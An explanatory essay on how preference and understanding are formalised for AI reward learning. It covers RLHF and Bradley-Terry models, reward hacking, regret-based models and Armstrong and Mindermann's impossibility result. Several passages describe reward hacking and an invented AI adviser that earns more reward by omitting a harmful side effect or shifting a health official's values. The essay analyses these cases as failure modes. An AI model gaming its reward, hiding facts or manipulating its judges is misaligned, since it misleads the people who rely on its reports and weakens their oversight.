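# Defining human preference and human understanding so that an AI can be rewarded for them

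## What a definition of preference or understanding has to do

An AI system can learn to act on what people prefer, or to help them understand something, only after its developers have turned "prefer" or "understand" into a quantity that a computer can calculate. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many ways to do this. They have suggested inferring a person's preferences from the choices the person makes, from how the person compares imagined outcomes, or from what the person would say if they knew more. One proposal for measuring understanding is to give the person a surprise exam. The definition matters in practice because companies already train language models on human judgements of which answer is better, and those judgements can rest on false beliefs.

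### Policies, rewards and reward learning

Most of the proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. A reward function assigns this score to each outcome or course of events. Training changes the system's policy to make the reward as large as possible. A policy is the full rule for how an agent, human or machine, acts in each situation. It can be as simple as a thermostat's, which fits on one line, or as complex as a language model's, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to every message.

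For chess, a programmer can write the reward function by hand: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer or a good health policy. Reward learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from what people do, choose or say. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses human judgements as an indirect measure of a target that developers cannot specify directly. Annotators compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the replies they pick. Developers then train the policy π to maximise

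average of r(x, y) − β · D(π, π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to message x, D measures how far the policy has moved from its behaviour before this stage, and β sets the price of moving.

Under the definition implicit in this procedure, people "prefer" a reply to the extent that the reward model predicts annotators would pick it.

### Why a rewarded definition becomes a target

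A definition of preference or understanding can describe people quite well and still go wrong once a system optimises for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is the true reward, representing what the developers want, and r̃ is the score they use. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better reply. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For these replies, the score depends on surface features that used to accompany good replies, such as length, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user. The paper uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the imperfect score strictly lowers the expected true reward.

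Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in experiments that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises. Optimising against an imperfect reward model could eventually reduce performance under a stronger reward model that served as the reference. The same thing happened when the system simply generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, so the effect does not depend on reinforcement learning as such. Selection is enough. (The reference was itself a model, so the experiments measure the damage against a better proxy and only indirectly against what people want.)

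Whether optimising a score does harm depends on the errors in it. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. If large errors are rare compared with large differences in true value, the top-scoring candidates will mostly be good. As large errors become more common, choosing higher scores gradually stops helping and can lower the expected true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case where further optimisation lowers expected true value the strong Goodhart regime, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

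A definition of preference therefore has to meet a higher standard as a reward than it would in a psychology paper. An optimiser selects for cases that score highly, including any that the definition scores highly by mistake, so the definition can fail even if it is right about nearly every case a psychologist would think to check.

### A health official and a missing figure

A judge's approval depends on both their preference (what they want) and their understanding (whether they grasp what they are judging). An AI can therefore receive a high score because the judge doesn't understand what it did.

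In an invented case, a health official must choose between two programmes, A and B, and relies on an AI adviser's account of them. A's effect on cancer is worth 3 to her, and B's is worth 1. A also has a side effect, worth −5 to her, that does not appear in the reported figures.

| Programme | Effect on cancer | Side effect | Worth on the reported figures | Real worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
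| A | 3 | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

She approves A. The numbers in the table measure how much she herself cares about each consequence, and she would stand by them, but she has never had occasion to apply the −5.

Now suppose that developers reward the adviser with the worth that the official sees in the programme she approves. If the adviser's account omits the side effect, the official approves A and the adviser earns 3. If the account includes it, she compares −2 with 1 and approves B, and the adviser earns 1. Omitting the side effect therefore gains the adviser 2 and leaves the official 3 worse off, even though every figure in the shorter account is true. *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), a post on how to reward an AI for giving people genuine understanding, describes an extreme version in which a strategy really would reduce the incidence of cancer,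 because everyone would be dead.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses a decision rule that shows how beliefs and preferences combine in one act. Suppose a doctor believes with probability q that a patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient (a false positive) carries a loss of c_FP, and missing an illness (a false negative) carries a loss of c_FN. The best rule is to treat when q is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), so if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5. Here q is the doctor's belief, and the threshold expresses her preference. If she declines to treat, an observer can't tell from her refusal alone whether she thinks illness is improbable or is unusually worried about needless treatment.

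Real officials resemble the invented one. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995), in *Evidence based purchasing*, sent 182 members of English health authorities and similar bodies a postal questionnaire about two programmes, one of them mammography, that expressed the same trial results in several ways. Respondents were significantly more willing to fund either programme when the results appeared as a relative reduction in risk. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* illustrates why with an example in which screening lowers breast cancer deaths from 4 in 200 women to 3 in 200, which is a relative reduction of 25% but an absolute reduction of 0.5%. It would be odd to say that the respondents' values changed with the way the results were expressed.

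Side effects are often left out too. Screening can detect abnormalities that would never have harmed the person, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and treating these can only do harm. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) notes that many official screening programmes mention this risk only in veiled terms or not at all. *Can facts trump unconditional trust?* (Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer, 2017) reports an experiment in which 897 German adults received one of two descriptions of a cancer screening test. Among those given a description drawn from real pamphlets, which left out the harms and used relative risks, 63.3% chose screening, compared with 53.8% of those given both benefits and harms in absolute numbers. The descriptions differed in format as well as content, so the omission may account for only part of the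 gap, and participants stated intentions but did not book a test.

Asking the official how sure she feels would not help much. Among participants who went against a hypothetical physician's advice, Wegwarth and colleagues found no difference in confidence between those who had read the poor description and those who had read the good one. Expertise does not guarantee understanding either. *US gynecologists’ estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening’s effectiveness* reports a survey of 401 American gynaecologists, 57.6% of whom said they regularly recommended a screening that a large trial had found to bring average-risk women no benefit and considerable harms. Those who recommended it were less likely to give estimates of benefit and harm close to the evidence, so in that group approval was, if anything, a sign of worse understanding.

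Disclosing the side effect is not enough to ensure understanding. When *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* told respondents that a drug doubled the risk of breast cancer, positive recommendations fell by more than two-thirds. They fell less when respondents saw the very low absolute risks. Both groups had heard about the side effect, but at least one of them presumably misjudged its size.

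### Choice or state of mind

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition the official prefers A, because she chose it. On the older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adopts, a preference is a comparative evaluation: a person judges X better than Y, whether or not she acts on that judgement. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as evaluations, since people choose an education, for example, by what they expect it to bring about and how they value those consequences. People also seem to have preferences among things they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some still hold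 that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. That definition may be enough for an economist describing a market, but the adviser's reward depends on which definition is used, because the official chose A while her evaluation of the consequences favours B.

### Four questions for any definition

A definition of preference or understanding can match the ordinary meaning of the word and still be a poor basis for rewarding an AI. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

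1. Can anyone compute it from data they can get? No data set contains a reward function directly. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out, every method of reward learning must therefore assume something about how people's preferences produce the behaviour on record, and those assumptions will not be exactly right. Some attractive definitions are very hard to compute at all. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those they would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This gives the right result for the official, who would pick B. But there is no easy way to work out such preferences from what a person now wants and the situation they are in, and a developer cannot reward a number that nobody can calculate.

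2. Is it right about people who are mistaken? For the official, a good definition of preference should yield B even though she approved A, and a good definition of understanding should register that she has missed something. The difficulty is to tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Suppose she learns everything and still chooses A. She may have slipped, or the side effect may bother her less than the table says: anything milder than −2 would make A the better programme by her own lights. Her choice fits both explanations.

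3. Does an AI rewarded by it gain by changing the person? The adviser could profit from her ignorance, as above, but it could also work on her values. If a few conversations brought the side effect's weight down from −5 to −1, A would be worth 2 to her and she would choose it with full knowledge of the facts. Judged by the values she started with, she would still be 3 worse off than with B. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning grew up around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences drift constantly, so the standard mathematics has no built-in objection to a policy that causes the drift. A ban on all influence would not work, since telling her about the side effect changes her as well. Which changes amount to manipulation, and whether a formal definition can pick them out, is in dispute.

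4. Does it still give an answer in situations nobody has met? A record of the official's past decisions may settle A against B and be no guide at all to a programme C with effects she has never weighed. Reward models have the same weakness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews evidence that accurate predictions of human comparisons on familiar kinds of data do not guarantee good behaviour from a system trained on those predictions; combining several reward models improves matters without removing every blind spot. Developers cannot avoid the problem by staying with familiar cases, because unfamiliar ones are a large part of the reason for using rewards in the first place. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that imitation keeps a system close to what people already know how to do, while maximising a reward can take it further. An adviser able to design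 programme C would need a reward that covers C before any official had seen it.

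## Preference as the reward that best explains choices

The formula behind most reward models dates from 1952, when the statisticians Bradley and Terry published a way of turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When options A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes this model as the backbone of reward modelling. Economists and psychologists use a version for any number of options, in which the chance of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of its reward. AI researchers usually call this version the Boltzmann model.

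To define a person's preference, developers search for the r that makes the person's recorded choices most probable under the formula. In practice, they minimise the sum of −log P(the choice the person made), so a choice that is very unlikely under r adds a lot to the sum. The person's preference is the r with the lowest sum. Anyone with a record of choices can calculate it, and since r is normally a neural network that takes the option itself as input, it also gives a number to options that nobody has compared.

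The occasional choice of the less-liked option is the only evidence of how large the difference in reward is. If someone picks A 100 times out of 100, the formula has no best answer, because a larger difference always fits slightly better.

### The official's 88 choices

Suppose the health official compares programmes A and B 100 times, using briefings that omit A's side effect, and picks A 88 times. The difference in reward that best fits her choices is the logarithm of the odds, ln(88/12), or about 2. This matches the gap in the reported figures, but the real gap is −3. If she knew about the side effect, she would pick A about 5 times in 100, according to the same formula.

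A developer could not detect the error from the fit, because the formula predicts her choices very well. Collecting 10,000 more comparisons from the same briefings would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

The trouble is that the formula allows for just one kind of mistake, random scatter. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes it, reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that the labels reflect the underlying reward apart from Boltzmann noise. So the official's 12 choices of B count as slips and her 88 choices of A count as her preference, although the 12 were the ones that served her. (No amount of behaviour can separate mistakes from tastes without further assumptions, and one remedy is to model what the judge saw.)

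Rewarding the adviser by the fitted r therefore restores its incentive to leave out the side effect. If its briefings also supply the next round of comparisons, the omission preserves the score that makes A rewarding for the adviser.

### What choices leave open when the formula is right

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that even if people know all the facts and choose exactly as the formula describes, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The paper works out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves, including comparisons and expert demonstrations, and how that ambiguity affects each use of the learned reward. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, the official's choices fit rewards of 2 and 0 just as well as they fit rewards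 of 102 and 100, and the same programme has the higher reward in both cases.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that the same ambiguity can lead to seriously wrong behaviour in tasks that extend over time. People compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and the usual method applies the formula to the sum of the rewards along each segment. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so every predicted comparison stays the same. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason developers often make every task last a fixed number of steps.

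A person's ranking of outcomes also doesn't determine which risks are worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has even odds of a win or a loss of 10. Someone who always prefers the outcome with the larger reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. Some randomness in the choices would help, because how often someone picks one outcome over another gives information about the difference in reward. It would also help to ask people to compare lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), which, according to Knox and colleagues, is how Skalse and colleagues set up the problem.

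Comparisons of single steps also don't determine the discount factor, which sets how much less future rewards count than present ones. Two learners could agree on every comparison and still differ on whether to accept a small loss now for a benefit later. The best-known applications to language models compare single steps.

### Judging how far behaviour falls short

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people add up rewards when they compare behaviour. One of their illustrations shows two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher sum, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

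Their alternative is that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. (Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, warns that reinforcement learning papers use "value" for this kind of forecast, while discussions of alignment use it for moral principles.) The chance of preferring one segment then follows the same curve as before, with the other segment's regret minus its own in place of the difference in reward.

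Suppose the robot that loses 1 point per step starts five steps from the goal. Moving two steps towards the goal and moving two steps away both sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Moving towards the goal leaves three steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving away leaves seven, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that a person prefers the move towards the goal.

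To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects watched a delivery van move around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road or 2 on brick, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions expressed these amounts in dollars, and subjects drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

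Because the subjects had learned the reward function, the researchers could check which model predicted their choices better. They scored each model by its average −log P on held-out choices, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret was clearly better, though neither model predicted the choices very closely.

The researchers then treated the reward function as unknown and tried to recover it from the choices. With large samples, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without that batch the model did worse than driving at random.

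In theory, the regret model also closes the gaps described above. If people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. But this relies on people recognising good behaviour when they see it, and the subjects in the experiment had been taught what counted as good. The change makes no difference for the official, because the regret model reduces to the original formula when two segments have predictable results, start in the same place and finish the task. Her lead for A would still be 2.

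### Means mistaken for ends

If people consider the future when they choose, a learner that assumes they don't will misread their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an example in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health, but in the second case the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

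Marklund and colleagues' model of choice has nearly the same form as the regret model. People judge a segment by the rewards in it plus V(end), what they expect to follow. Suppose a developer fits the usual formula, which has no term for expectations, to such choices. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same situation, and the comparisons link all situations together, then unlimited data yields V plus a constant, so the learned "reward" consists entirely of anticipation. With longer segments, it becomes a mixture of reward and anticipation.

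Rewarding an AI for reaching promising situations can do harm, even though it might seem to point the AI in the right direction. The paper shows this with an example that has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. The agent then reaches the instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 and where it can either stay or move on. Moving on leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start.

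Let M = 100 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps per round and earns 99, or roughly 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it is +5 because people are pleased to see an agent get there. Under this learned reward, always moving on earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

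The error in the learned reward is small next to the prize of 100, but it does so much damage because the real goal is hard to revisit, while the stepping stone is always available. Marklund and colleagues prove the general result only for this three-state example, and they concede that their definition of mixing reward with anticipation is probably too strict for real settings.

However, in a longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) cite some evidence from a video game. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on professionals' choices between transcripts. Good therapy starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute,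 and builds up from there. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI therapist might earn the most reward by repeating one-minute successes forever.

Knox and colleagues would fix the problem by fitting a better model of how people judge. Marklund and colleagues are less hopeful because it may be impossible to separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example, mixing the two even slightly is enough to produce the worst outcome. They cite later work by Knox's group that gives this worry some support. If people judge by regret and the learner mistakes the function learned from their judgments for reward, the best policies stay the same in theory. But when that function was only approximately right, agents trained on it did badly in a set of test environments.

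### Judges with limited attention

In the original formula, an even split between two options means that they are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a preprint, separates two reasons for an even split. The options may be close, or the difference between them may be large but hard to notice. The revised formula is

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (true gap)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B. In the original formula, it equals the gap in reward. Here, the non-negative term β measures how much attention the person gives to the differences that matter, and it can vary between comparisons. The default η represents anything that makes the person favour an option regardless of its merits, such as its position on the page or a familiar format.

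The official's log-odds for A are 2 and her true gap is −3. One explanation is that she pays no attention to the relevant differences (β = 0) and the presentation adds a default of 2 in A's favor. Another is that she pays full attention (β = 1) and the default is 5, the size of the missing side effect. A third is that she pays full attention, there is no default, and the gap is +2, so A suits her better. All three predict that she chooses A 88 times in 100. Xing proves more generally that for any set of rewards, some defaults make it fit the data perfectly. A larger reward model or a longer record of choices can't show which explanation is right without some outside restriction on attention or defaults.

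Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when there are no defaults and most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards put B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

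This kind of inconsistency can be detected, because if a single reward explains all the choices, the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After exclusions, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. The share of the pattern that no single score could explain was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008).

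So a single score does not quite fit, but the misfit is tiny, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people and many questions, and pooling them could produce loops even if no one's attention lapsed. The result is therefore better evidence against an exact common reward than for Xing's explanation.

Response times might distinguish a close call from a hidden difference, even if labels can't. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time carried some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried almost none. This was a test of eyesight, though, and it's not obvious that timing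 would help with the official, because she has no reason to hesitate over a side effect that nobody has shown her.

### People who are still learning what they like

All these models treat a person's preferences as settled when the record begins. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026, also a preprint) considers someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommender that treats the early choices as settled preferences will misjudge what this person likes.

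Abdel Sadek and colleagues first change the formula by replacing the true reward with the person's current estimate of it. At time t, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × estimate at time t), where β now measures how reliably the person acts on the estimate, and the estimates gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option so far and converts those shares into rewards by taking logarithms. The researchers prove that if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when the person hardly ever chooses some of the options. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer can also match the person's long-run choice probabilities, by the paper's measure of their difference.

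They also study a person about whom they assume much less, only that the average reward lost by not always taking the best option falls to zero. An observer can learn which option is best for such a person, but nothing reliable about the others. This is because someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else, or may enjoy every genre equally and never bother to switch. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, so any method of inference must be badly wrong about one of them. Early mistakes and random variation in choices are useful to the observer, because without them nothing shows how the person ranks the options they pass over.

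Suppose the official makes her 100 choices, then sees hospital statistics that reveal the side effect, and from then on picks A only 5 times in 100. After 900 more choices, she has picked A in about 13% of all 1,000, which corresponds to a difference of −1.9. This estimate has the right sign, and it moves towards −3 as the early choices become a smaller share of the total. But the guarantee depends on her own estimates approaching the truth. If the adviser writes all the briefings and leaves out the side effect, she will go on choosing A 88 times in 100.

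## Why behaviour alone cannot define a preference

Each model above makes an assumption about how people turn what they want into choices, for instance with random slips or limited attention. A developer who gets this assumption wrong will misread the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they err. The developer therefore cannot avoid the risk by inferring both from the behaviour. The paper also argues that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many theories fit the data, does not help.

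### One policy, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. In symbols,

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. An observer sees only π and has to work back to p and R. Any pair (p, R) that produces exactly the observed policy is a candidate.

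Suppose the health official picks programme A. Three different explanations predict that choice. She may choose well, in which case A is better by her own standards. She may always pick the worse option, in which case B is better. Or her reward may be zero whatever happens, and she picks A from a habit that no reward could change.

A second observation does not settle the matter. Suppose she always picks A when given the short briefing, which omits the side effect, and B when given the full one. At least five pairs fit both choices.

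| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What an adviser maximising this reward would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect chooser | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 for picking A from the short briefing or B from the full one, otherwise 0 | Send either briefing |
| Perfect fool | Picks the option with the lowest reward | The same figures with a minus sign | Overrule her choice if it can |
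| Creature of habit | Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Trusting chooser | Believes the briefing and picks the better programme | A: −2, B: 1 | Send the full briefing |
| Trusting fool | Believes the briefing and picks the worse programme | A: 2, B: −1 | Send the short briefing |

The trusting chooser is the official as the example describes her. The trusting fool has the same figures with every sign reversed, and she picks whichever option looks worse. For her, the effect on cancer counts −3 for A and −1 for B, and the side effect counts +5. On the short briefing A looks worse, so she picks A. On the full briefing A is worth 2 and B is worth −1, so she picks B. An adviser that maximised these reversed figures would hide the side effect and leave the official 3 worse off, even though its model of her predicts every choice correctly.

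A policy also covers what people would do after someone has manipulated them. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes a man buy a product. His behaviour fits both a planner that chooses perfectly, which implies that he wanted the product, and a planner that allows for advertising, which implies that the advertisement overrode what he wanted.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward. So the official's choices are compatible with a reward that depends only on the colour of the folder each programme comes in. Computer scientists call a result of this kind a no-free-lunch theorem because it shows that no method can do well without some assumption about the problem.

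The theorem assumes an observer who knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and exactly how the environment works, so its conclusion does not depend on a shortage of data.

When an AI acts on the wrong pair, its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

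A case with two programmes shows where the half comes from. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI picks a programme worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An AI that commits to either programme risks the full 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) derives a similar limit for systems that learn from a record of someone's past. Two possible worlds could produce identical records even though the person prefers a different action in each. A procedure's chances of naming the right action in those two worlds then add up to at most 1, so its chance in at least one of them is no better than 1/2. More records of the same kind don't change this limit. According to the paper, direct and reliable declarations of preference,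 interventions, or justified restrictions on which worlds are possible could help.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is stronger, because their observer already knows the policy, which includes what people say about themselves and how they respond to interventions. People's statements narrow down their possible preferences only if we assume the statements are reliable.

### Why this is worse than ordinary ambiguity

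In the previous section, several rewards could fit choices made exactly as the formula describes. That ambiguity is mostly milder. Some of it is harmless, such as an added constant, and some disappears when the observer sees the person in more environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing that this reduces the ambiguity, provided that the person's behaviour follows a known model.

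*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a case in which the ambiguity remains even if the person is almost perfectly rational, because the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. Suppose a host thinks a guest is equally likely to like only tea or to like tea and coffee equally. Offered both, the guest takes tea. A guest who likes only tea was certain to do this, while one who likes both had a 50% chance, so the host should now put the probability of tea-only at 2/3. The probability would be no higher even if the guest were perfectly rational. But if the host offers only coffee or nothing on the next visit, a rational guest's answer will show whether they like coffee.

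The new offer works only because the host assumes the guest is rational. If the guest declines the coffee, he may dislike it, or he may have a groundless prejudice against something he would enjoy. The host can keep making offers, but a flexible enough theory of the guest's errors can make any answer consistent with the prejudice.

### The argument from simplicity

Most of these explanations look contrived, and scientists normally discard contrived theories by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann use the most general formal version they know of, Kolmogorov complexity, which defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

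The perfect chooser, the perfect fool and the creature of habit are called degenerate pairs. Anyone can build them mechanically from the policy, and there is an argument that they are close to the simplest pairs possible.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the policy needs a program only slightly longer than the pair's.
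2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the creature of habit, the planner outputs the policy and the reward is zero. For the perfect chooser, the reward is 1 whenever the action matches the policy, and the planner looks for the highest reward. The perfect fool needs two extra minus signs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest pair of all.

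The same reasoning applies to the trusting fool. A program for the trusting chooser becomes one for the trusting fool if we reverse the signs in its reward function and have its planner minimise reward instead of maximising it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program's length hardly changes.

What counts as "small" depends on the programming language. A contrived language could express the right pair with the single symbol 0 and require very long code for every other pair, so the theorem covers only languages in which steps like these take little code.

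### Is the right pair longer?

These steps do not show that simplicity favours the wrong pair, because that also requires the right pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. Suppose the right pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, at a million bits, and the code for turning a policy into a degenerate pair adds 100. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the right pair would be about 10^30 times as probable as a degenerate one.

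Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with mostly informal support, some of it weak. They point out that human biases are complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the question is which needs the longer program. They also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, but a short program could exist without anyone having found it.

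A better argument is that a sensible pair not only predicts what people do but also implies how badly they err in each situation. The trusting chooser's regret is 3 on the short briefing and 0 on the full one, whereas the perfect chooser's is 0 everywhere. For a real person, the list of errors would be enormous. In one experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This information makes the pair longer unless some short program can compute it from the policy.

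People also differ over what counts as an error, and their behaviour doesn't seem to determine these differences. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that reflects one side of such a dispute contains information about whoever drew it up.

The conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) also published three reviews of it. One reviewer objected that c might be large, in which case an exponentially large number of pairs would count as "among the simplest", and that the submitted version did not justify its assumption about the complexity of the right pair. An explanation of that assumption convinced the reviewer, who raised the score but still saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem,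 which Everitt and colleagues had in effect already proved. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data and argued that existing methods perform well enough in practice, even without a guarantee that they recover the true reward.

The sign reversal holds whether or not the conjecture is true. A program that maximises total benefit is about as long as one that minimises total cost, so even if the right pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

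Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't make Occam's razor work either. The creature of habit runs as fast as the policy. The perfect chooser is slower, because it has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward function's source code can avoid the delay. Another proposal, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, excludes all three degenerate pairs but admits a hybrid that acts from habit in half of all situations and chooses perfectly in the rest.

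### Why physics survives the same argument

If this reasoning were sound, it might seem to make Occam's razor useless in physics too, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. They could equally posit an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and the list would be only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates it.

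Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the choice between theories with identical predictions matters less in physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. But two accounts of a person's preferences can agree on everything the person will ever do and still lead to vastly different results once an AI maximises them. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he draws a related distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behaviour and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

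Under this reply, simplicity may still work for prediction. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether it should guide decisions of any kind. The economist Milton Friedman held that a choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well "must to some extent be arbitrary", and the paper objects that he never explained why scientists should choose just one. An AI could keep several pairs under consideration and hedge between them. That is prudent, but the coin toss above is already a hedge, and it still risks half of the worst possible regret.

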